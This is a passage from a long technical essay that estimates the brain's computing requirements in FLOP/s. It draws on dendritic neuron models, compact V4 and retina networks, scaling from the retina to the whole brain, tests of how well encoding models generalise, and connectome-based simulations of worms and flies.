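Beniaguev and colleagues' result doesn't establish their conclusion that a cortical neuron is a sophisticated computing unit and that cortical networks are "deeper" than their wiring suggests. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even if it takes a supercomputer to predict the hurricane. A neuron could likewise be hard to predict because of physical details that contribute nothing to the animal's behaviour.

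A neuron can also use its dendrites for an important task that is easy to imitate. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think the physics of its dendrites and cell body carries out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. A program could do the same calculations directly, without simulating the membrane. In the mouse visual cortex cells that Ujfalussy and colleagues modelled, dendritic depolarisations sharpen each cell's preference for edges at a particular angle, yet one curve accounts for most of the voltage.

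Some recent evidence suggests that complex neurons are at least useful in principle. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks of ELM neurons with a fixed total number of parameters, and varied how many neurons each network had and how complex they were. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best, both at adding spoken digits and at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. For the text, the best network tested had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Intermediate complexity was also best when they fixed the number of FLOP instead of parameters.

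Those memory counts are close to the 10 to 20 needed to imitate the layer 5 cell, though this may be a coincidence. Training could also adjust everything inside each artificial neuron, whereas in Beniaguev's picture of the real cell, learning changes only the synapses, and the later layers of the imitating network represent fixed physics. A real cell might therefore have complex internal machinery that it can't adapt to most tasks.

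Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching the simulated cell something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed layer 5 cell on an easier problem, sorting up to 2,000 input patterns into two groups. But they used the learning rule of the perceptron, a unit that only sums its inputs and applies a threshold, so success at such a task wouldn't show that the dendrites were necessary. It would be better to give the full cell, the cell without NMDA channels and a point neuron the same inputs and training, and look for tasks that only the full cell could learn.

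Even if the full cell did better, that wouldn't show that it uses this advantage in an animal. To find out, experimenters would need to record a large share of one cell's synaptic inputs along with its voltage while the animal behaves, as Kim and colleagues call for. They could fit a simple model and a more complex one to the recording, and check whether the spikes that only the complex model predicts carry information about what the animal sees or does. They could then block the dendritic spikes and measure whether the animal gets worse at the task. If the spikes that the simple model missed carried no such information, and blocking the dendritic spikes had no effect on performance, the simple model would be enough for that task, even if it predicted the cell's activity poorly.

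## Whether fewer parameters mean less computation

A compact V4 model has only about 12,000 parameters, but estimates of the brain's computing power are in operations per second. The number of parameters determines how many weights a computer has to store, while the number of operations also depends on how often it uses each weight.

### One weight, thousands of multiplications

A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights, but sliding it over an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 750,000 multiplications. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the work, but the filter still has 75 weights. A readout with a separate weight for every position in the original image has 10,000 weights but uses each only once, so it takes 10,000 multiplications.

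The compact V4 models contain both kinds of layer. Cowley and colleagues don't give operation counts in their preprint, so the figures below are calculated from the layer sizes they describe, assuming a typical pruned model with 50 filters in each of the first three layers and 7 in each later one.

| Layer | Positions | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 3,750 | 47 million |
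| 2 | 56 × 56 | 3,750 | 12 million |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 1,600 | 1.3 million |
| 4 and 5 | 28 × 28 | 450 | 0.4 million |
| Readout | 1 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Total | | about 15,000 | about 60 million |

The total is a little above the published 12,000 parameters because the filter counts are approximate. The model needs about 120 million FLOP per image, counting both multiplications and additions. The first layer does nearly 80 percent of the multiplications with a quarter of the parameters, while the readout has over a third of the parameters and does about 0.01 percent of the multiplications. Du and colleagues' V1 minimodels are similar. Their 16 first-layer filters have 10,000 parameters and need about 130 million FLOP per image.

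The compression looks less impressive when measured in multiplications rather than parameters. Before pruning, the student network had 136,000 parameters and needed 163 million multiplications. Pruning removed about 91 percent of the parameters but only 63 percent of the multiplications. The difference arose because pruning deleted most of the filters in the late layers, where each weight is used in relatively few multiplications, but only half of those in the first layer.

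The large model's 25 small networks need about 4.5 billion multiplications, 75 times as many as a compact model. Including the ResNet50 layers that feed them would raise that ratio, though probably not double it. So cutting parameters 5,000-fold cuts operations only roughly 100-fold. The reductions differ because the compact model uses each weight about 4,000 times per image, while the large model applies its weights to small grids of 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 positions and uses each one about 85 times.

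Sharing filters across neurons reduces computation more than it reduces the parameter count, whereas pruning does the reverse. Running 219 separate compact models on one image would take about 13 billion multiplications. The single network with 50 shared filters in each early layer predicts the responses of all 219 neurons with about 94 million, or 0.43 million per neuron. That is about 140 times fewer multiplications, although the shared network has only 12 times fewer parameters.

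Converting these figures into FLOP/s also requires choosing how often the model runs. The monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds, which suggests ten images a second. At that rate, a compact model on its own needs 1.2 billion FLOP/s, and the shared network needs about 8.5 million FLOP/s per neuron.

### What the retina takes

The oldest estimate of this kind doesn't use recordings from neurons at all. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated the retina as a machine-vision system. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

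1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The figure of ten images a second comes from the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Carlsmith points out that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and using that rate would multiply the result by five. His main objection is that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. But Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected the figures for robot vision to be accurate.

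The Stanford convolutional network predicts the spikes themselves and needs far more computation. The calculation appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). The network's input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over 40 time points, and it makes a new prediction every 10 milliseconds:

- The first layer applies eight filters, each 15 by 15 pixels and 40 time points deep, at 36 by 36 positions. This takes 187 million FLOP.
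- The second layer applies eight filters of 11 by 11 to the first layer's eight outputs, at 26 by 26 positions, for 10.5 million FLOP.
- The readout for one ganglion cell takes 10,816 FLOP.

The total is 197 million FLOP per prediction, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Nearly all of this computation is in layers that many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share them, one for each input pixel, each cell would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s, and a million ganglion cells would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. If only 15 cells share them, as in a typical experiment, the retina would need over 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the 2,500-cell figure but is unsure how to choose the right number.

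The calculation also assumes that the computer applies each large filter in a single step. During fitting, the Stanford team built these filters from chains of 3-by-3 filters, and the parameter counts match chains of seven for the first layer and five for the second. Running the chains directly gives the same predictions with fewer parameters, and it takes about 30 million FLOP instead of 197 million because several small filters in a row need fewer multiplications than one large one. With 2,500 cells sharing the network, the retina would then need about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

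A model with fewer parameters can need far more computation. By Carlsmith's count, Batty and colleagues' recurrent network for primate cells does about 53,000 multiplications per step, roughly one for each of its weights, and takes a step every 0.83 milliseconds, which comes to about 10⁸ FLOP/s. To predict a single cell, the convolutional network uses about a quarter as many parameters but about 150 times as many FLOP/s. It applies its filters at many positions and reprocesses the last 400 milliseconds of images at every step, while the recurrent network processes one new frame of 31 by 31 pixels and keeps information from earlier frames in its memory.

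Carlsmith assumes that every ganglion cell needs its own recurrent network, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. This estimate is probably too high, because Batty and colleagues' networks shared features between cells.

For comparison, simulating the retina with one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment per cell would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, since the retina has about 10⁸ cells and each compartment needs about 10⁶ FLOP/s. The table also includes an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, which Carlsmith cites. The estimate assumes one multiplication, 12 times a second, for each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses.

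| Method | FLOP/s for the retina | Saving against the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One Hodgkin–Huxley compartment per cell | 10¹⁴ | |
| Recurrent network, one per ganglion cell | 10¹⁴ | None |
| Convolutional network, 2,500 cells sharing | 10¹³ | 10-fold |
| One multiplication per synapse | 10¹⁰ | 10,000-fold |
| Edge and movement detection (Moravec) | 10⁹ | 100,000-fold |

The saving in computation ranges from nothing to five orders of magnitude, but nobody has tested the estimates with the largest savings against recorded spikes. The recurrent network predicts about 80 percent of the explainable variance and the convolutional network about 60 percent. No one has measured the simulation's accuracy either, so the table compares how much computation the methods need without adjusting for differences in accuracy.

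The savings also depend on the simulation used as the reference. Giving each cell 264 compartments, as Dai and colleagues did for excitatory cells in the cortex, would multiply every saving by 264, although many retinal cells are too small to need that many. Leaving out the retina's 95 million rods, which contribute little in bright light, would reduce the savings. Baccus counts 5 million cones and about 10 million other cells. Simulating only those, with one compartment each, would take about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just twice what the convolutional network needs.

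Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a more efficient model might have about one unit per retinal cell, or one for every two or three interneurons, with each unit a linear filter followed by a threshold. If such a model did one multiplication per synapse at the Stanford network's rate of 100 steps a second, it would need about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the single-compartment simulation needs. Baccus thinks scaled-up models of this general type would probably reproduce the retina's output. He also expects that adding some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms would make his networks simpler. If so, including some biophysical detail could reduce the amount of computation.

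### One output cell stands for many cells

A network that predicts a ganglion cell's responses also replaces every cell between the photoreceptors and that ganglion cell, so comparing the network's computation with that of a single simulated neuron gives the wrong answer.

The convolutional network needs about 9 million FLOP/s per ganglion cell, about a thirteenth as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley simulation of the retina. A single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes only 1.2 million FLOP/s, but the human retina has about 100 cells for every ganglion cell, and simulating all 100 with one compartment each would take 120 million.

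A compact V4 model with 12,000 parameters uses 1.2 billion FLOP/s, which would be enough to simulate a neuron with a thousand Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. The model may still save computation, because it also does the work of all the cells upstream of the neuron. But it would be wrong to count all the computation needed to simulate those cells as a saving, because they provide input to every other V4 neuron too.

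The safest comparison covers a whole circuit, setting the computation needed to predict all its outputs against the computation needed to simulate all the cells that produce them. This can be done at least roughly for the retina, because it has a clear boundary and a known number of output fibres. For V4, it would require a model of every neuron in the area and a simulation of everything upstream.

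A program that replaced the whole visual system would calculate the early features once and reuse them across neurons, so the relevant measure is how much computation each extra neuron adds. In the Stanford network, an extra ganglion cell adds about 1.1 million FLOP/s. In the shared V4 network, an extra neuron adds about 157,000 FLOP per image, or 1.6 million FLOP/s at ten images a second.

Both figures are close to the 1.2 million FLOP/s of a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment. This is partly a coincidence, since the V4 network updates only ten times a second and the compartment 10,000 times. Nearly all the added computation comes from readouts that multiply every feature at every position, including positions where a neuron's weights may be close to zero. Skipping those positions could reduce the figures substantially. As they stand, the networks save little or no computation per additional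 neuron compared with the simplest Hodgkin–Huxley model, but they clearly save computation compared with models that have many compartments.

### Sharing weights and sharing activity

Neurons in these networks that respond to different parts of the scene can share weights, as bipolar cells of one type do in Meister's equations. This greatly reduces the number of parameters but saves no multiplications, because the computer still has to apply the filter at every location. Neurons that respond to the same part of the scene can also share results, as the 219 V4 neurons do when they all use one set of early features. This saves both parameters and multiplications.

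Sharing results could save far more computation if neural activity were simple enough. Meister describes a popular view that the responses of millions of neurons follow a few hidden variables, typically two or three. Researchers who hold this view record thousands of neurons and look for a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, on which the whole population's activity lies.

Suppose 1,000 neurons all connect to one another. Updating them takes a million multiplications per step, one per connection. If their signals to one another always depend on just three variables, a program can calculate those three from the neurons' activity with 3,000 multiplications, then calculate every neuron's input from the three with another 3,000. That is about 170 times fewer multiplications, and the ratio grows with the number of neurons. If the whole brain were like this, counting neurons or synapses would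 greatly overestimate the computation it requires.

Meister considers this view "obviously wrong" for the retina. Its million output cells carry different signals. Cells of the same type have receptive fields that barely overlap, so roughly one cell of each type covers any point in the scene. Cells of different types at the same point do receive related signals. But even if all 40 or so types were completely redundant, the retina would still have about 25,000 independent outputs rather than three.

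He extends the argument to the early visual cortex, where neurons are arranged in a map of the visual field and so must represent different places. For the rest of the brain, he argues from plausibility. He thinks it would be odd for the primary visual cortex to use a billion neurons on a million-dimensional input while the prefrontal cortex used a billion to represent three variables. If an animal does one task in which only a few quantities change, the experiment can reveal only a few dimensions, even if the brain region uses many more at other times.

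The anatomy of the retina and early visual cortex provides a strong argument against a drastic reduction in computation there. The argument is weaker for areas that have no map of the visual field. Even for those areas, the low-dimensional view needs evidence from animals in rich surroundings, because a program that tracked three variables would work only while the animal kept to the task.

Low dimensionality and low information are also different properties. Meister estimates that human perception extracts about 10 bits a second from cone signals that could carry 10⁹. A program that only had to produce the right behaviour might therefore ignore much of what the retina sends. That could partly explain why edge detection takes 10⁹ operations a second and spike prediction takes 10¹³, though nobody knows in advance which bits an animal will need.

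### Scaling the retina up to the brain

Scaling an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain requires choosing a measure of size, and Moravec used volume. He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That is only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons.

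Carlsmith applied several scaling factors to three estimates for the retina:

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | From edge detection (10⁹) | From the convolutional network (10¹³) | From the recurrent network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
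| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

Some of the spread comes from uncertain anatomy, since published weights for the human retina differ by a factor of 20, from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. The largest difference comes from whether one scales by neurons or by synapses. The retina has about ten synapses per cell on these figures, while the brain has a thousand or more per neuron, so scaling by synapses gives a result at least ten times higher than scaling by neurons, and possibly a thousand times higher.

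Moravec preferred mass and volume to neuron count because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred neuron count, arguing that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare fairly by volume. If most of the computation is in combining inputs, as it is in the artificial networks, synapse count seems a more natural measure. But the number of weights in these networks is not close to the number of synapses in the tissue they model, so this argument is not decisive.

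Differences between the retina and the brain could also make the estimate too high or too low. The retina is specialised for one set of tasks, and has to be thin and transparent because light passes through it to reach the photoreceptors. Moravec argued that evolution has probably packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important. If so, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computation. When asked whether retinal and cortical neurons need similar amounts of computation, Baccus answered "maybe". He told Open Philanthropy that feedback in the cortex might make spike timing important to the millisecond. A network that updated every millisecond instead of every 10 milliseconds would need ten times as many operations, but it still wouldn't need to simulate ion channels.

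### Why the higher figures are weak evidence

Estimates based on the two neural networks put the brain's computation at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, mostly above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible from counting the brain's parts. Carlsmith's range comes mainly from assuming that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

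The same reasoning applied to the retina's billion synapses gives 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Moravec's and Sarpeshkar's estimates both fall in that range, but the convolutional network's 10¹³ is at least a hundred times above it, so the two approaches disagree about the retina before any scaling. Part of the reason may be that most retinal cells signal continuously instead of in spikes, which makes a count of spike arrivals too low. The rest is either unnecessary computation in the networks or computation that the synapse count leaves out.

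Carlsmith suspects that some of the networks' computation is wasted, partly because their FLOP/s depended on choices such as the size of the input patch. He was also surprised that the retina's functions other than detecting edges and movement could multiply the computation by 10,000 or more. An efficient image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten colour images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels. The retina network needs twice that for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, although the classifier presumably detects edges too and also recognises the object.

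The chained filters support his suspicion, since they cut the convolutional network's arithmetic more than sixfold without changing its predictions. The network still does about 20 times as much arithmetic as the top of the range for the retina's synapses. A network that stored its earlier results, instead of reprocessing 400 milliseconds of images at every step, might come closer to that range.

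However, the networks still miss much of the explainable variance, and a complete model might need to be bigger. Carlsmith also noticed in 2020 that deep networks needed a lot of computation both to predict the responses of retinal cells and to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron, which might mean that neurons really are complex. The cortical neuron is now much weaker evidence for this, because the Branch-ELM matches the seven-layer network with about a thousandth of the FLOP/s. No one seems to have tried as hard to minimise the operations in a retina model.

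### Starting from the visual cortex instead

Carlsmith's other functional estimate is based on a task instead of recorded spikes. EfficientNet-B2 classifies photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He assumes the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons.

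He needs two more numbers, both of which he describes as made up. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity used for this sort of classification. The other is how much more computation a network would need to match people fully, including on unusual images and with far more than 1,000 categories.

| | Share of capacity used | Extra computation needed | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
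| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 10-fold | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 100-fold | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, a fully human-level classifier would need 10¹² FLOP/s and would do the work of 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. At that ratio, the whole brain would need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

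Recordings give only a loose guide to the first number, because the share of V1's activity that a network predicts isn't the same as the share of V1's computation that it does. Cadena and colleagues kept about half of the monkey V1 neurons they recorded, and a network trained to classify objects predicted about 15 percent of the total variance in the ones they kept. That comes to at least 7 percent of V1's activity, more than the 1 percent in the table's high row. A larger share would lower the estimate for the brain.

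The choice of task matters just as much. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels every object in a picture, needs about 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2. An estimate based on EfficientDet-D7 could be a couple of orders of magnitude higher, unless finding objects also uses a larger share of the visual cortex.

The share may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even "at least a millionth" isn't a safe answer, because there is no true fraction for it to be a lower limit on. He still takes the calculation as weak evidence that the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. Getting above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that classifying images as well as people do takes a thousand times EfficientNet-B2's computation, and that this is only 1 percent of what V1 does.

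## Whether the results carry over to new inputs and other brain regions

Estimates that scale up from the retina or the visual cortex assume that the fitted models have captured what those circuits compute. But most accuracy scores only measure how well a model predicts responses to new images from the same collection as the training images, shown to an animal whose head is fixed in place. A circuit could do much more than these tests cover, and a model could score well without capturing any of it.

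### Training on one kind of image and testing on another

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) recommends training a model on one population of images and testing it on a different population, which is a harder test than the usual one. Macaque data show the largest drops in accuracy on such tests. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) used V4 recordings from three monkeys that had seen two sets of images. One set showed computer-rendered objects on unrelated photographic backgrounds, and the other contained abstract patterns generated by an optimisation procedure. They fitted readouts from 38 vision networks to the neurons' responses to the objects, then tested the readouts on both sets.

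For ResNet50, the network that Cowley and colleagues also started from, predictions for new object images had a correlation above 0.6 at 85 percent of the recording sites. For the abstract patterns, only 38 percent of sites reached 0.6, and 40 percent fell below 0.4. Noise can't explain much of this drop, since the comparison included only neurons that responded very consistently. When Ren and Bashivan instead fitted the readout weights to the abstract patterns, the same network features predicted responses to those patterns better, but almost none of that accuracy transferred to the objects.

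Models also predict less accurately after much smaller changes in the images. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded mainly from IT in seven monkeys, using 8,233 photographs. They sorted the photographs by a simple property such as contrast or colour saturation, trained models on the lower three-quarters and tested them on the top quarter. Accuracy, measured as a squared, noise-corrected correlation, was only 20 to 66 percent of what it was on a random quarter. It tended to be lower when the test images were less like the nearest training image.

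Models of mouse cortex have done better on new inputs. *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition*, by Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, describes a 2023 contest to predict V1 activity in mice watching natural videos. A second track used five other kinds of stimulus: moving dots, flashing dots, drifting striped patches, moving noise and still photographs. The table gives each model's correlation with the neurons' average responses, and the last column compares the squares of the two correlations.

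| Model | New natural videos | Other stimuli | Share of squared correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.542 | 0.429 | 63% |
| Second place | 0.493 | 0.336 | 46% |
| Third place | 0.457 | 0.333 | 53% |
| Baseline with fixed filters | 0.321 | 0.223 | 48% |
| Baseline with a recurrent layer | 0.207 | 0.106 | 26% |

The organisers withheld responses to the other stimuli from the five mice used for scoring, but released them for five more mice. Contestants could therefore have trained a shared core on those stimuli, so the table may overstate how well the models carry over to new stimuli. The same caveat applies to a later result from Willeke and colleagues. On single trials, the competition winner scored 0.29 against 0.22, and they narrowed the gap to 0.33 against 0.30.

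Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training every part of their model only on natural video. With a core trained on eight other mice, a model of a new mouse needed only 16 minutes of that mouse's data to reach a correlation above 0.55 on drifting striped patches, while models trained on one mouse needed over an hour. More natural video therefore improved predictions for stimuli it didn't contain, so at least part of the failure to generalise comes from too little data. The macaque models may do worse because they use features from recognition networks and fit only a readout, though the species and stimuli differ too.

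### What a small model can leave out

How small a model can be depends on the images used to test it. Suppose a neuron has a mechanism that operates in only one image in a thousand but then changes the response by three standard deviations. The mechanism contributes about 3² × 0.001, or 0.9 percent, of the variance, so a model without it loses less than one percentage point of explained variance. A test set of a few hundred images would probably contain none that trigger the mechanism.

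Cowley and colleagues' pruning rule deletes the filters whose outputs vary least across 5,000 photographs, so a filter for something that photographs rarely contain would be among the first deleted. It is unclear whether this is why their compact models exaggerated the responses to synthesised images, because nobody compared them with the unpruned models on that test.

Ren and Bashivan found that, for many V4 sites, ResNet50's first layer predicted responses to the object images almost as well as its best layer did, but later layers were much better at predicting responses to the abstract patterns. Someone who shrank the model using only the object images might have concluded that the first layer was enough. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* also reports that brain scans of people viewing synthetic images revealed differences between models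 that did not appear in tests on natural images.

A model that works on everything an animal sees must therefore be at least as large as the smallest model that works on photographs, though it may not need to be much larger. A fair test would compress a V4 model while keeping it accurate on photographs, abstract patterns and video, then count the remaining filters.

### Activity that doesn't come from the image

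Neurons throughout a mouse's brain stay active even when the mouse has nothing to look at. According to *Facemap*, a 2023 paper on tracking mice's faces with video, this activity follows running, whisking, sniffing and grooming, with different neurons following different combinations. The signals continue while the mouse is watching something. In Aman Saleem and colleagues' virtual corridor experiment, described earlier, V1 responses also depended on where the mouse thought it was. A model that receives only the image can't predict these influences on neural activity.

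Giving a model information about behaviour has helped little. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percent when Wang and colleagues removed the part of their network that receives running speed and pupil size, and by 2.3 percent when they removed the part that corrects for eye and head position. These figures probably understate the influence of behaviour, because noise correction removes much of that influence from the score. Running speed and pupil size also leave out most of the animal's facial movements.

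Neural activity contains a lot of information about behaviour. Willeke and colleagues predicted behaviour from the recorded neurons, with correlations of 0.80 for gaze, 0.76 for pupil size and 0.75 for running speed.

Monkeys seem to be different. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports that body and face movements accounted for very little of the trial-to-trial variability in V1 and two neighbouring areas. Movements appeared to matter when the researchers didn't control for what fell on the retina, because eye movements change the visual input. The recordings were sensitive enough to detect the modest effects of attention, so this is good evidence that behaviour is a smaller problem for models of monkey V1.

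Even in the best case, most of a single neuron's activity remains unexplained. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* combined the stimulus, behaviour and the brain's internal state in one model of visual cortex. The model accounted for 27 percent of the variability in single neurons and 53 percent in the average activity of the population. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the rest is noise and how much is unmeasured computation.

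The two percentages fit the idea that much of the unexplained variation is noise, since random variation that differs from neuron to neuron would cancel out in an average. However, Willeke and colleagues found that one second of a population's activity predicted the next second about as well as the video did. Even when their model had the video, adding the activity of more neurons kept improving its predictions, up to the 2,048 they tried. So some of the variation that an image-only model can't predict lasts for a while and is shared between neurons. This part isn't purely random, but these results don't show that the animal uses it.

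The possible explanations have very different effects on a computing estimate:

- If the remainder is chance, a program can leave it out, or add one random number per neuron.
- If it reflects a few slowly changing states, such as arousal, the program needs a few more inputs. Twenty such variables would add about 40 FLOP per neuron at each update, compared with the 157,000 FLOP per image that an extra neuron adds to the shared V4 network.
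- If it reflects detailed signals from other brain areas, the visual cortex is doing work that image-based models miss, and the program must compute those signals as well.

Only the last would raise the estimate much. The contest results don't settle the matter. All three winning models could combine information from anywhere in the image, but Turishcheva and colleagues say the data can't show whether these long-range interactions carry visual information or signals about behaviour.

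### Learning and feedback

The models' weights are fixed after fitting, whereas synapses in the cortex keep changing. Most of the models also leave out the cortex's feedback connections.

Learning could add more to a program's memory than to its arithmetic. The first layer of a typical compact V4 model applies the same 3,750 weights at 12,544 positions. If the synapses at each position could learn separately, the program would have to store about 47 million weights instead of 3,750. Running the layer would still take 47 million multiplications per image.

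Changing the weights would take more operations. A simple rule adjusts each weight in proportion to the activity on both sides of the synapse, which takes about three FLOP per weight. Running the layer takes two FLOP per weight, so applying the rule after every image would multiply the total by about 2.5. Real synapses may follow more complicated rules with several hidden quantities each, which would increase the total further. But many of these quantities probably change slowly, so a program could update them less often.

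Feedback connections take the same arithmetic as forward ones, one multiplication and one addition per update. A network that needed five passes through its layers for each image would use five times the FLOP of a single pass. The effect on accuracy could be more serious. In a one-way circuit, an error made at one stage passes through the later stages once, but in a loop it can come back. If a fraction g of the error returns on each cycle, the total error grows to

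1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the original. With g at 0.5 the error doubles, and with g at 0.9 it grows tenfold. A model that is accurate enough for the retina might therefore be too inaccurate inside a cortical loop. Some loops work the other way and correct errors, as a thermostat does, so this argument can't fix the accuracy needed without knowing the circuit.

So far, recurrence hasn't improved predictions much. The recurrent baseline had the lowest score in the mouse contest, and the winner handled time with fixed filters. Wang and colleagues included a recurrent component, but they credit their model's accuracy mainly to the amount of training data. In both recurrent models, recurrence provided a memory of earlier frames but did not represent feedback from later brain areas to V1, so these results are weak evidence about what that feedback does.

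### Whether the retina is an easy case

Meister accepts that the retina learns less than other circuits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), he said researchers had looked for sophisticated learning there, such as storing images, and had not found it. The retina adapts to light over seconds to many minutes, but he said a model with three changing variables captures this adaptation about 80 percent correctly. He thinks ordinary forward processing would account for most of the computation.

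He denies that the retina is unusually simple in other ways, noting that it has many cell types and probably uses almost every known neurotransmitter. This reply and Moravec's claim that the retina is unusually dense in computation both make it less likely that a typical cortical neuron does far more forward processing than a retinal one. Neither point covers the effects of loops or learning, about which the retina provides little evidence.

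There is also a selection effect, since researchers have modelled the circuits they could study most easily, and these may be easy to compress as well. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the edges of the nervous system are better understood than the middle because experimenters control the input to a sensory system and know it is the relevant one, and they can measure the output of the motor system very accurately. Someone who records spikes in the hippocampus doesn't know which features of them matter and which are accidents of how the tissue works. Meister also doubts that most brain regions have a single function that anyone could state, because they are so heavily interconnected.

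Some of the properties that make a circuit easy to study also make it easy to compute. A circuit that runs in one direction and keeps the same function from day to day is easier to measure, and a network with fixed weights is more likely to fit it. Results from such circuits may therefore not carry over to others. The choice of cells adds to this problem, because most studies drop neurons that respond unreliably to images, and those may be the neurons most involved in something other than processing the image.

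Some evidence suggests that the effect is modest within the visual system. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between mouse V1 and three higher visual areas, although neurons in the higher areas respond to more complex features. All four areas are early in the visual pathway, and there is no comparable result for regions involved in planning, memory or decision-making.

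### Worms and flies

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986. Simulating each neuron as one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment would take about 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Using 264 compartments per neuron would take about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which a single graphics processor can easily supply. Yet no published simulation seems to reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour.

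The main obstacle to emulating the worm is missing data. The wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each synapse or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits, and some chemical signals pass between neurons that share no synapse. The lack of a working emulation is therefore not evidence that neurons need a great deal of computation, though it does show that having far more FLOP/s than could plausibly be required isn't enough to produce one.

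Researchers have made more progress with the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 point neurons and 1.5 million connections from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Cells of the same type share their settings, so the network has only 734 adjustable parameters. The team trained the network to detect motion in videos, without fitting it to neural recordings. Its neurons' responses then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

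At 100 updates a second, the 1.5 million connections would need about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. One Hodgkin–Huxley compartment per neuron would need about 5 × 10¹⁰, or roughly 180 times as much. This supports Meister's view outside mammals and in a circuit with many recurrent connections. However, much of the agreement concerns general properties, such as a cell's preferred direction of motion, which are easier to predict than responses to natural scenes. The network also receives no information about what the fly is doing, though *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that running engages neurons across the upper part of the brain.

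Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach beyond vision with an integrate-and-fire model of the whole fly brain, based on the brain's wiring and each neuron's transmitter. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding. For a fly's simpler reflexes, wiring therefore seems to matter much more than the biophysics of individual cells.

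### Replacing a circuit with its model

Experimenters can use a model to design new images and then show them to the real neurons, as Cowley and colleagues did in monkey V4. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes the same method in mice. This is a demanding test of the model's predictions, but the animal's own circuit still does the work. It would be more convincing to put the model in the circuit's place:

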